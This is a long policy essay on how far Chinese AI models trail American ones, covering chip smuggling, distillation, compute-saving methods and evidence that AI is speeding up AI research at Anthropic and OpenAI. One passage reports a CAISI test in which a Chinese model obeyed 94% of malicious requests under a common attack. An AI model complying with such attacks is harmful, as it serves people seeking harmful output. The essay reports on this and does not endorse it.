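The four-month figure measures how long ago closed models were as good as the best open ones are now. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous newsletter writer scaling01 distinguishes this from the time the follower will need to reach the leader's present level, which can be much longer. Epoch AI put the gap at 8 index points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. OpenAI released those two models eight and a half months apart, so a follower improving at OpenAI's pace would need more than eight months to improve by that much.

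CAISI found a larger gap partly because it used tests that developers could not have trained on. It estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty together. CAISI estimates that GPT-5.5 has about a 93% chance of solving a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro has an even chance of solving. The two were nearly level on competition mathematics, where both scored above 90%. But on a private test of translating programs between languages, GPT-5.5 scored 78% and V4 Pro 44%. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek chose for its own report, V4 Pro appeared only about two months behind.

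CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which also runs the export controls, but it fixed its list of tests before it saw the results. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, is consistent with CAISI's results and estimates that public benchmarks understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. Private tests may overstate the gap, because testers often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, which may serve them badly. CAISI avoided this by running V4 Pro itself, and it reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores as a check.

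AISI found that Chinese developers' models had been catching up in hacking ability. In 2025 the open models it tested were 6 to 10 months behind. GLM-5.2, which Zhipu AI released in June 2026, matched a four-month-old Claude model on 70 short tasks and a Claude model nearly seven months old on a simulated attack on a company network. AISI warned that this did not show whether open models would repeat the big gains that Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made in April.

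The next strong Chinese model, Kimi K3 from the Beijing company Moonshot, trailed the best American models in cyber tests. In July, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported that it completed an average of 17 steps of a 32-step network attack, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. It never took full control of a target in 41 exploit-writing tasks, while the American models did so in 20. But Kimi K3 finished the whole network attack once in ten attempts, which until then only four publicly released models, all closed, had done.

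Percentage gaps are harder to interpret than time lags. Bloomberg Intelligence put the American lead at a record low of 3% in October 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains*, because DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 on the LiveBench test, against 83.4 for Anthropic's best model. Seven weeks later, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported 65 for the leading American model and 47 for the leading Chinese one on a different index, whose makers had recently changed its method. American companies had also released a stronger model in between. The 3% gap is a poor guide to the time lag, since scores on any test bunch together as models approach the maximum.

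Six to eight months is a better estimate of the lag in 2026 than four, and the lag was probably longer on the hardest tasks. But even eight months is about half the lag one would expect from China's share of compute.

### Rented and smuggled chips

Many of the foreign chips that ChinaTalk counted never entered China. Chinese developers rented Nvidia's best chips in foreign data centres, mainly in South-East Asia, until BIS restricted the practice in November 2026. A Hindustan Times editorial that month said remote access was probably more important than smuggling. It cited an IFP estimate that the two together had given Chinese AI companies roughly twice the compute they would have had from domestic production and legal imports alone.

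If compute grows fourfold a year, doubling a country's compute shortens its lag by six months, so without rented and smuggled chips China might have been a year or more behind. There is some direct evidence that the rented chips mattered. Tom's Hardware cites a Reuters report that Zhipu delayed its releases because it had lost access to advanced chips, while data centres elsewhere in Asia had capacity they could not fill.

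A data centre can end a rental the day a rule changes, but a smuggled chip keeps working for years. The Hindustan Times editorial therefore preferred letting Chinese firms rent from trusted providers, because the threat of cutting them off would give Washington more leverage than a complete ban.

The highest estimate of smuggling is from SemiAnalysis, where Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) wrote in *No Red Flags* that more than 1.5 gigawatts' worth of restricted Nvidia chips had ended up in China. If all of those chips were in Nvidia's NVL72 racks, which draw about 0.8 kilowatts per H100 equivalent, 1.5 gigawatts would run about 1.9 million H100 equivalents. The total would be lower if some were older chips, which use more power for the same work. Epoch AI had estimated 660,000 H100 equivalents by the end of 2025, with 1.6 million as the highest plausible figure.

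The SemiAnalysis figure comes from private data that it sells to clients, so outsiders can't check it. Its public evidence is trade statistics. China reports server imports from Taiwan worth 75 times what Taiwan reports sending to China. Most of that gap arises because Taiwan records the country it ships to and China records where the goods were made, so a Taiwanese server that goes through Malaysia appears only in the Chinese figures. Prices are stronger evidence that AI servers are reaching China this way. Servers that arrived through Malaysia and Indonesia cost $350,000 to $450,000 each on average, and Nanos and colleagues argue that only AI servers cost that much. They count at least $11 billion of this trade in 2026.

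At $400,000 for a server with eight chips, $11 billion would buy about 220,000 chips. If they were all B200s, they would equal roughly 550,000 H100s, less than a third of what 1.5 gigawatts implies. The public figures therefore support a very large smuggling trade but not the whole SemiAnalysis total. Nanos and colleagues say the biggest source is chips re-exported from the United States, and that their trade figures leave out chips that Malaysian companies bought and rented to Chinese users. They add that a Chinese company can legally build a data centre in the United States and use it from abroad.

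If smugglers had brought in enough chips to raise ChinaTalk's total by half, the predicted lag would fall from about 15 months to 12, which is still longer than any lag measured in 2026. The rest of the difference between the predicted and measured lags has to come from how Chinese developers used their chips and what they learned from American models.

### Techniques that save compute

DeepSeek has published some of the best-known methods for saving compute. When a language model writes, it stores numbers about every earlier word and rereads them for each new one. DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention (MLA) compresses these numbers, so the chip needs less memory and spends less time waiting for data from it. Its group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) reduces the compute needed for reinforcement learning, in which developers often train a second model to judge how well the first is doing.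 GRPO removes the second model. It has the first model attempt the same problem several times and rewards the attempts that beat the group's average.

Mixture-of-experts designs save compute too. Alibaba's Qwen3 has 235 billion parameters but uses only 22 billion for each word. This takes about a tenth of the arithmetic that using all of them would, though a model that used them all would probably be somewhat better.

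Savings from separate techniques overlap, so adding them up would overstate the total. Comparing whole models works better. DeepSeek's May 2025 version of R1 took about an eighth of the training compute of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released three months earlier, and scored almost exactly the same on Epoch AI's index. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, took about an eleventh of the training compute of GPT-5, released nearly six months earlier, and scored slightly below it.

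Some of this saving is progress that any developer would have made in the time between the two releases. If better methods cut the compute needed fourfold a year, as Amodei guessed, they account for a factor of 1.4 for R1 and 1.9 for Kimi K2.5. That leaves about a sixfold saving in both cases.

That is impressive, but the comparison overstates how efficient Chinese developers are as a whole. Epoch AI marks its estimate for GPT-5 as speculative. The figures cover the training of the finished models and leave out the experiments, which usually take more compute. American companies also differ greatly in efficiency. Epoch AI guesses that xAI used nearly eight times as much compute for Grok 4 as OpenAI used for GPT-5, and Grok 4 scored lower.

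A fairer comparison might be between Alibaba's Qwen3 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, two open models released within two weeks of each other in the summer of 2025. The two companies used almost the same amount of compute to train them, and Qwen3 scored 145.8 to gpt-oss-120b's 140.8. The margins of error overlap, and OpenAI had no reason to make a free model its best work, but the result is some evidence that Alibaba used a modest amount of compute well.

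### Distillation

A developer can also save compute through distillation, in which a stronger model writes examples and the developer trains its own model on them. In *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Epoch AI considers distillation the most convincing explanation of how developers with a tenth of the leaders' compute keep up, but the evidence is patchy. When DeepSeek distilled R1 into versions of Alibaba's older Qwen2.5, the resulting models matched scores that would otherwise have taken several times as much pretraining compute on a set of graduate-level science questions, and roughly hundreds of times as much on a set of mathematics problems. This spread suggests that the gains depend heavily on the test. Across a broad range of tasks, Epoch AI guesses that distillation reduces the compute needed several-fold, but less than tenfold.

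A small model can learn only so much from distillation. R1 scored 71.5% on the science questions, while the distilled model with 32 billion parameters scored 62.1% and the one with 1.5 billion scored 33.8%. Distilled models may also do well mainly on tests that resemble their training examples. That would fit CAISI's finding that V4 Pro was two months behind on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose and eight months behind on CAISI's own, though CAISI did not attribute the difference to distillation.

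American companies see unauthorised distillation as theft. Anthropic accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on Claude's outputs. MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens this way, compared with only about 4 billion for the distillation of R1. Chinese models now face closer US scrutiny and possible bans because of the accusations, according to The Straits Times. Several leading Chinese laboratories deny that distillation is behind their progress, Tom's Hardware reports.

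Both sides may be partly right. Anthropic can count the tokens that suspicious accounts took from Claude, but it can't tell from that count how much they improved another company's model. Nathan Lambert, who researches open models, wrote that 100 billion tokens could "meaningfully improve" a model's post-training, the stage that follows pretraining. He added that a model needs large-scale reinforcement learning of its own to reason well in many different settings. Chinese developers still have to build the practice environments for this and pay for the compute.

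This limit matters more each year. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that post-training used about 5% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's compute in early 2024 and is projected to use 55% by late 2026. If most post-training compute goes to reinforcement learning, copying outputs will save a follower a smaller share of the total compute.

American developers can also make distillation harder. They hide most of a model's reasoning, which is the most useful part to copy, and Anthropic described stronger defences in October 2026. Tom's Hardware cites a report in The Information that DeepSeek was struggling with the change. The surest defence is to offer the best models only to a few trusted customers, but this gives up revenue from everyone else.

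### Whether scarcity made China efficient

Critics of the controls argue, with some justification, that the controls pushed Chinese developers to do more with less compute and so strengthened a competitor to the United States. A company that can't buy more chips has a good reason to try risky ideas that might save a lot of compute. A company planning a huge training run would lose far more if such an idea failed, so it tends to use methods it trusts. Robert Lea, the Bloomberg Intelligence analyst behind the 3% figure, attributes China's gains partly to researchers' skill in optimising models for domestic hardware, and thinks those gains raise questions about how useful the controls are.

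But American developers can apply DeepSeek's published methods to far more chips, as RAND argued after R1's release. Some techniques help the leader more. Epoch AI notes that the transformer saves more compute in larger training runs, and that companies with a lot of compute, mainly OpenAI and Google, also developed scaling laws and reasoning models.

Inventing efficient methods also takes compute for experiments. MiniMax and Zhipu spent much more on experiments than on final training runs, so they were evidently not just copying others' methods. Qian writes that compute shortages leave researchers at Chinese companies less free to try new ideas, which makes it harder to recruit people working in the United States. She considers advanced chips and memory the binding constraint on Chinese AI, ahead of talent, data and electricity.

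People in the Chinese industry have not talked as if the controls helped them. Tang Jie of Zhipu said that the gap between American and Chinese AI might be "actually widening". DeepSeek had failed to train R2 on Huawei's chips, but by late 2026 it was planning to pretrain an upcoming model on domestic chips.

The low prices of Chinese models are imperfect evidence of efficiency. AISI estimates that a long simulated attack cost $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with V4 Pro, though V4 Pro got less far. CAISI found a much smaller price advantage when it compared V4 Pro with an American model of similar ability. V4 Pro was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, by up to 53%, and more expensive on the other two, by up to 41%. Prices also depend on how much money a company is willing to lose. Lea expects China's AI industry to stay unprofitable until as late as 2030 because of a price war in a market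 with more than 1,100 language models.

The controls probably pushed Chinese companies to look harder for ways to save compute, and may have helped them win users who want cheap models. It is much less likely that the controls left these companies closer to the best American models than they would have been with unrestricted access to chips. A developer with DeepSeek's methods and more Nvidia chips would be better off than one with only the methods.

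Open publication also limits how long anyone keeps such an advantage, because a method published by a Chinese laboratory reaches its American and Chinese rivals at the same time. Chinese laboratories may become less open, and Epoch AI sees signs that Alibaba is moving towards closed releases. If they shared less, American companies would learn fewer of their compute-saving methods. Chinese laboratories would also learn less from each other, which matters because the country's chips are split between many companies.

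### What a steady lag means for compounding

A four-month lag would leave Chinese developers very little room to get closer. Epoch AI points out that even if they learned an American method on the day of a release, they would still need perhaps three months to train a model with it. Reported reproductions have been fast. Several laboratories followed OpenAI's o1 with reasoning models within months, and a small academic team came close to rebuilding AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months.

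By Epoch AI's measure, the lag has averaged seven months since 2023, the same as the steady lag in the two-country model. The model's numbers were only illustrative, so the match doesn't establish the real spillover rate. A short and fairly constant lead is still what one would expect if discoveries leak quickly.

Advocates of tighter controls can reasonably conclude that Washington has never tested a real chip shortage. China got half its compute through rental and smuggling and some of its models' ability from American outputs, and the United States could restrict all three. If each added several months to China's progress, restricting them all might extend the American lead beyond a year. In the model, China's lag depends much more on spillovers than on its compute, so measures against distillation might matter more than measures against smuggling. But ideas would still spill over to China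 through published papers and researchers who change jobs, even if no one there could use Claude.

Sceptics can draw the opposite conclusion from the same record. Despite four years of controls and American spending many times larger than China's, the US lead on Epoch AI's index has not stayed above about a year and shows no clear upward trend. If AI were already greatly speeding up its own development, the lead should have begun to grow. Epoch AI guesses that the lead stayed about the same because the compute gap did.

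Data from these years cannot settle the question, because AI was doing too little of the research. In April 2026 Epoch AI judged the gains from using AI in AI research noticeable but not yet "game-changing". It expected this to change within a few years, and thought the gap in ability could then widen even if the gap in compute stayed the same. Whether it does will depend on how much the leading companies' own models speed up their research, and on how much of the resulting progress they release in a form that others can copy.

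## Spring and summer 2026: Anthropic's 2028 scenarios and the evidence on AI speeding up AI research

On 14 May 2026 Anthropic published *2028: Two scenarios for global AI leadership*, which predicted that the American lead would grow and was the most confident statement of the compounding-lead argument so far. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington*, the essay came out while Trump was visiting China and Congress was debating chip controls. The essay contained almost no figures on how much AI was speeding up AI research. Anthropic and OpenAI published some figures in September, and an outside group that spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic published more in November.

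### A lead of 12 to 24 months

In the scenario Anthropic wants, Washington tightens its controls, and by 2028 American models are 12 to 24 months ahead of Chinese ones and pulling further away. In the other scenario, Washington does nothing more and Chinese models stay only a few months behind. China gains the advantage anyway, because it deploys its models faster at home and sells cheap AI abroad from Huawei and Alibaba data centres.

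Anthropic divides the competition into four "fronts": how capable a country's models are, how well its businesses and government adopt them, whose AI the rest of the world runs on, and whether the country stays politically stable through the economic upheaval. It considers model capability the most important, but concedes that China could make up for weaker models by adopting them faster. It says little about political stability.

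Anthropic also dislikes the word "race", because a race has a finish line and this competition doesn't. That fits awkwardly with its view that people will very probably look back on 2026 as America's "breakaway opportunity", since a contest that never ends may offer other good chances to get ahead. Anthropic sees urgency because AI is starting to do AI research. Better algorithms can't replace chips, it argues, because finding them takes experiments, which need chips. As models do more of the research, Anthropic expects this loop between chips and algorithms to tighten, so that "compute advantage compounds into algorithmic advantage, and from there into a durable lead". In January 2025 Amodei had called this only a possibility.

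The essay describes two other ways a lead could compound, neither of which requires AI that improves AI. Better AI would speed up research on chips, biotechnology and materials, which would widen the military lead. Better AI would also attract allies, who would buy American AI and help set its rules, much as in Amodei's entente.

To get the longer lead, Anthropic asked Washington to spend more on catching smugglers, stop Chinese developers from using restricted chips in foreign data centres, and close gaps in the controls on chipmaking equipment. It wanted a law stating that distillation attacks are illegal, and help for American laboratories to share intelligence about them. It also supported the administration's efforts to export American AI. It argued that chip controls would help against distillation too, because a laboratory needs a minimum amount of compute to distil well.

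Anthropic supports some of its claims much better than others:

| Claim | Support in the essay |
|---|---|
| Huawei will make 4% as much compute as Nvidia in 2026 | A published comparison of the two companies' plans, though from its high case for Huawei |
| With tighter rules, America would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector | One study |
| Chinese developers train on restricted American chips | Criminal charges, government statements and press reports |
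| DeepSeek's R1-0528 obeyed 94% of malicious requests under a common attack, against 8% for American models | Tests by CAISI |
| Governments can put new AI capabilities into the field within weeks | A discussion of the war in Ukraine |
| A lead of 12 to 24 months is possible | No calculation |
| A compute advantage compounds into a durable lead | An argument, without measurements |

Anthropic doesn't explain its forecast of a 12 to 24 month lead, but a simple model of a steady lead gives a similar figure. If compute grows fourfold a year, a country with 11 times as much compute is about 21 months ahead, and any ratio between 4 and 16 gives a lead within Anthropic's range. The forecast therefore doesn't require the lead to compound, which makes it more believable but makes the claim that AI speeds up AI research less important to it. The forecast may still be too high, since the lag that testers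 measured in 2026 was only about half of what China's share of compute implied, and half of 21 months is about ten. Stopping distillation might bring the real lag closer to the simple model, though nobody knows by how much.

### Ding on how slowly technologies spread

Two weeks later Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, replied in *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, an issue of his newsletter ChinAI. He compared Anthropic to a church that holds its beliefs without considering contrary evidence, and listed seven assumptions he considered unfounded.

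His most important objection is that general-purpose technologies, ones like electricity that change many industries, take a long time to spread. He found this pattern in the more than ten he studied for his book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*. Electricity changed armies over decades, mainly through communications, transport and logistics rather than striking new weapons, and he expects AI to follow a similar course. In response to Anthropic's "weeks, not years", he said people had exaggerated how far armies had built AI into their drones.

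If Ding is right, a lead of a year or two matters little, because it ends before the leader has reorganised its economy or army around the new technology. Ding also worries that controls push China to develop its own advanced chips and a supply chain that later controls can't reach. That hardly matters over two years but could matter a great deal over a decade or more, and Amodei himself expected China to catch up in chips within 10 to 15 years.

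Ding also doubts the assumption in Anthropic's second scenario that China would be better than the United States at using AI. China has large cloud companies, but its businesses adopt cloud computing at half the American rate. In forthcoming research, he finds that China lags well behind in sharing technology, facilities and staff efficiently between its military and civilian industry. If China is slow to adopt new technology, having models nearly as good as American ones would help it less than Anthropic fears.

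His complaint about slipping dates is weaker. He reads the new essay as moving Amodei's date from 2026 or 2027 to 2028, but Anthropic wrote only that it expected such AI "to have arrived" by 2028, which is compatible with the earlier dates.

Ding dealt with AI that builds AI mostly through one example, a team of three OpenAI engineers who built a software product without writing any of the code by hand. For a while they spent every Friday cleaning up the AI's bad code, and their main work became designing the environment and feedback that the agents needed. Ding argued that if three experts at an AI company had to change their work that much, a whole economy or army will take far longer to adapt. One reader who admired the book replied that Ding had not taken seriously the chance that AI would improve massively in a short time.

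For a compute lead to compound, AI has to spread only through a handful of laboratories whose staff build the tools themselves, not through the whole economy, and in those laboratories it has spread fast. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's median researcher made modest use of coding agents at the start of 2026 and was using more than $600 worth a day by mid-August. Ding's history is therefore much better evidence about what the leader could do with its lead than about whether the lead would grow.

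Some uses spread quickly even outside the laboratories. With access to Anthropic's Mythos Preview, Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, fixed more security bugs in April 2026 than in all of 2025. Ding sees this as a wake-up call, but also as a sign that many of Mozilla's systems were already fairly well defended.

Ding raised two further doubts about using a lead for safety. In a model of AI races by Armstrong and colleagues, extra competitors make a race more dangerous when AI is weak but can make it safer when AI is more capable, so a large American lead would not necessarily be safer. Tighter chip controls would also undermine cooperation with China, especially if governments want to use the chips to verify agreements. He thought the controls might be justified anyway, but that Anthropic should have admitted this drawback. He partly accepted one of Anthropic's points, since China's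 rules on reporting software flaws might require a Chinese developer to tell the government first about flaws found by a model like Mythos.

IFP later made some of the same recommendations as Anthropic, but read the evidence more cautiously. It was responding to a July 2026 letter in which more than 1,300 employees of AI companies called for tools to pace automated AI research. IFP found good evidence that companies were automating research quickly, but much less on how much this would speed up progress. It said full automation might only keep progress at its present rate, and a shortage of data could slow it further. It still wanted tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment to give the United States more time and leverage to manage the risks, a reason that holds even if compounding turns out to be weak.

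### How the laboratories measured themselves

Anthropic argued in *When AI builds itself*, published in June, that public benchmarks can show how capable models are, but only evidence from inside AI companies can show how much the models speed up AI development. This is right, but it means that the companies with the most at stake in the answer collect most of the data.

In September Anthropic published an index of how much of its research Claude was doing. The index uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from level 0, where people work without AI, to level 5, where AI works with no human involvement. At level 3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At level 4, where Anthropic says Claude "leads" the work, AI does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led 26% of the work in August,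 up from under 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above, and none was at level 5.

IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains how Anthropic built the index, which the company described as a prototype. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from July's work logs, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into a tree of 542 categories, 378 of them at the finest level. Claude then investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model assigned the level, so Claude models were assessing Claude's own role in the work.

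Even an accurate index would not measure speed. If Claude did 26% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, research would go only about 1.35 times faster. Claude also helps Anthropic's researchers with the rest, so the speedup could be higher, but one slow human step can hold up the whole process. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review became the bottleneck at Anthropic once Claude was writing most of the code.

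On 6 September, OpenAI announced that it had an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its evidence came mainly from usage records. By mid-August, its research organisation ran 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. Before June, agents had worked fewer hours than people. If an hour of agent work achieved as much as an hour of a researcher's, agents would have roughly quadrupled total research effort. OpenAI doesn't claim this, and warned that overall progress probably wouldn't keep up with such figures.

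OpenAI also used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had done what researchers asked. Success rates generally rose from January to July, but over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. High-level planning made up a tiny part of what the agents wrote. The number of experiments per researcher reached a record in August, though OpenAI acknowledged that its compute had also grown a great deal. The technology writer Ramez Naam read OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. Even on OpenAI's more favourable reading, higher success rates for agents do not prove that research as a whole is moving faster.

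One episode in OpenAI's data supports the idea that chips limit research. On 7 August the company restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons, and in the following week the chips assigned to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59%. Researchers moved other work onto the freed chips, which offset about 85% of the drop. They evidently had more experiments waiting than chips to run them, as the compounding-lead argument requires.

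Staff surveys are the weakest evidence. METR (2026), a Berkeley nonprofit that tests AI models, reviewed a survey that Anthropic had used in its February risk report. METR wanted a bigger sample, different framing and more detailed answer options, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing response as negative. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, by autumn staff who used Anthropic's best internal model believed it made them about 12 times as productive, double what staff had reported for Mythos 5 a few months earlier.

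### Whether progress sped up

A better test is whether models are improving faster. On Epoch AI's index, the best released models had improved at a steady rate of about 14 points a year since September 2024. IFP noted that as of August 2026 Epoch AI's data showed no recent speed-up, while Anthropic's version of the index showed a faster trend starting with its Mythos models.

A faster trend is weak evidence if it rests on one strong model. Todd warned in the spring, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, that the Mythos result might be a fluke. He also looked at METR's measure of how long a task AI can complete, based on how long the task takes people. At an 80% success rate, the newest models before Mythos were on the old trend or slightly below it.

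Anthropic's safety policy calls for stronger safeguards once AI doubles the pace of progress. In its public risk report of August, the company judged that AI had sped up its research a good deal but had not yet doubled the pace. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below a twofold speed-up and called it plausible that the company had already passed that level. Anthropic also did not claim a sustained doubling attributable to AI in the September system card for Claude Opus 5.5, its report on the model's tests. The card put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more, according to the blogger Zvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

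In the same month, Cunningham and colleagues judged the loop too weak to sustain itself without more people or chips. Such a loop can still speed up research, but not indefinitely.

The strongest evidence for the premise came in November. METR staff, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models. METR concluded in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

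METR's central estimate was that Anthropic's models were improving at 1.9 times the old pace, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable choices in the analysis gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The result depends a good deal on models that Anthropic had not released. Zvi points out that someone who sees only the public models can still describe the record as one jump at Mythos and no other change of pace.

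METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the speed-up. According to Rodriguez's summary of the finding in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, hiring, new data or a research breakthrough may have started it but can't explain why it lasted. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October. Progress was 1.9 times as fast as before, so AI alone would have made it roughly 1.7 times as fast.

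This is much less than the twelvefold gain that staff reported for themselves. People may misjudge how much AI helps them, but one would also expect this gap if experiments and human decisions limit the pace. The gains may also not have had time to show, since Anthropic finished training its three newest internal models only between July and October.

Outsiders can't choose between these explanations, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including its analysis of bottlenecks. METR did write that it saw no significant bottleneck to further acceleration. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said the details were commercially sensitive and might give other developers a "roadmap" for going faster. If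 he is right, the methods behind the speed-up could spread easily once known, and any lead they create depends on keeping them secret.

METR's study shifted the views of some people who had expected a smaller speed-up. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI risk researcher, had forecast a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, Zvi notes. In a separate review of Anthropic's August risk report (2026), METR judged it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed its warning threshold. On 9 November Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, did not meet the threshold, but that this judgement was uncertain. The next day it told investors that it had met the threshold, based on "what we expect from future models", *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner 2026) reports.

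### What a growing lead would look like

A doubling of Anthropic's pace shows, at most, that AI speeds up AI research at one company. For the American lead to compound, American research has to speed up more than Chinese research, and the difference has to come from chips.

Epoch AI's numbers show that this would become visible only slowly. Suppose China starts seven months behind, both countries improve by 14 points a year, and American developers then double their pace while Chinese developers do not. After a year the lag is nine and a half months, still within the range of 4 to 14 months that Epoch AI has seen since 2023. After two years it is fifteen and a half months, which would be hard to miss. If Chinese developers also double their pace once their models reach the level at which the Americans sped up, the lag stays at seven months, though the gap in points ends up twice as large.

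Any test would also have to account for chips. If the compute ratio rose over the same period, a longer lag would not be enough to show compounding, because more chips lengthen a lead even if AI does not speed up research. Convincing evidence would be a lag that kept growing while the ratio stayed about the same, or a speed-up that was consistently larger at companies with more compute.

No public result shows either. The lag on released models has stayed fairly steady, and METR's data allow only a rough comparison between companies. When METR included models from all developers, the speed-up fell from 1.9 times to 1.4 times. That could mean Anthropic was pulling away from its rivals, which would be a small example of a growing lead, though METR did not show that chips were the cause. But METR also suggested that the drop might instead be because the earlier figures for Anthropic's models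 were too low, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than others do.

Released models are an imperfect guide to the American lead, because American companies now use their best systems internally for months before anyone else can. This delay may matter more for compounding than for ordinary competition. Anthropic complained in May that Chinese laboratories use American models as tools in their own AI research. Once a company releases the model that speeds up its research, a rival with access to it speeds up too, without needing the chips to train such a model. The lead could therefore grow mainly while the best research models are private, when the public can't measure it.

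Companies could publish more without giving away their methods. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes metrics for this purpose, because ordinary benchmarks may not reflect how companies use AI in practice. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* found that existing evidence was insufficient and depended almost entirely on what companies chose to release. Zvi's *AI #196* reports that in November OpenAI published how well its successive models predict text after pretraining and called on other companies to do the same. Such figures would help answer the question about China only if Chinese developers published them too.

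For now, the people best placed to judge the American lead are those who can see one side's unreleased models. On 30 November Amodei wrote that American laboratories were rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). In May Anthropic had described the lead as "at least several months". Both statements are too vague to show that the lead has grown, and 6 to 12 months would still fall short of the 12 to 24 months that Anthropic hoped to lock in.

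## Charges that developers back controls out of commercial interest

Anthropic supplies much of the evidence that AI speeds up AI research. It also lobbies for chip controls and sells models that compete with Chinese ones. Since 2025 critics have accused the company of using fear to get rules that suit its business. Most of them were talking about safety regulation, which would bind American developers, and only a few about chip controls.

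### What each charge was about

Of all the charges, Nvidia's against Anthropic is the most directly about chips. On 30 April 2025, two weeks before the AI Diffusion Rule was due to take effect, Anthropic published a post that backed the rule and asked for tougher action against smuggling. The post mentioned smugglers hiding chips in prosthetic baby bumps and packing them with live lobsters. Nolan (2025) reports in *Nvidia slams Anthropic for telling ‘tall tales’* that Nvidia dismissed these stories and accused Anthropic of trying to "manipulate regulators to capture victory in AI". Anthropic replied that national security was bigger than any single company's interest.

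Anthropic was right that smuggling was a serious problem, as trade figures from 2026 confirm. Nvidia had a point about the anecdotes, though, since a rack of servers is too large to hide under clothing.

Jensen Huang made his best-known attack on Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei in response to a question about jobs, not chips. In Paris in June 2025, a reporter asked him about Amodei's forecast that AI could replace half of entry-level office jobs. *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says he disagrees with almost everything* (Nolan, 2025) reports his answer that Amodei "believes that AI is so scary that only they should do it". *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei escalates war of words with Jensen Huang* (Lichtenberg, 2025) reports that Amodei denied ever claiming this and called it an "outrageous lie". Nvidia then accused Anthropic of "lobbying for regulatory capture against open source". Regulatory capture means that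 an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it.

David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, made the same charge in October 2025. Pietsch (2025), in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*, quotes him blaming Anthropic for a "state regulatory frenzy" of AI laws that was hurting start-ups. He repeated the charge in August 2026, saying that a federal regulator would be "a DMV for AI", after the offices that issue American driving licences, and would handicap the United States against China. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*, reports Amodei's reply that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow the biggest developers and exempt smaller ones.

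The charge grew louder after Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* in September 2026. He proposed outside evaluators inside every leading laboratory, limits on the pace of progress agreed among developers in democracies, and an attempt to coordinate with China. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Tech Policy Press, 2026), Karpf argued that these proposals "all benefit Anthropic" and that the company would revise them if they got in its way. He thinks Amodei believes what he writes, but that Amodei's concern "clearly takes a back seat to his commercial ambitions", since he isn't worried enough to delay Anthropic's share listing. Most importantly, Karpf argues that bank supervisors work because the government can fine a bank, while evaluators who depend on a company's goodwill end up like Arthur Andersen, the auditor that failed to stop the fraud at Enron.

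*Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*, published in The American Conservative in October, argued that if the leading developers agree to slow down, they can all cut their enormous spending on training without fear that a competitor will overtake them. It said that exempting small firms is no defence against the charge of forming a cartel, because Gerard Swope, the president of General Electric, also exempted them when he proposed government-backed cartels in the Great Depression. Its one sentence on chip controls says they undercut Chinese competitors "in the name of geopolitical competition".

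An agreement among American companies can't bind Chinese ones, so an American cartel would need another way to stop them from overtaking it, and chip controls are the obvious candidate. But Amodei also defends the controls on safety grounds, arguing that a lead over China lets American developers slow down. The controls would serve a cartel and a cautious industry equally well, so nobody can tell from the policy alone which one its author wants.

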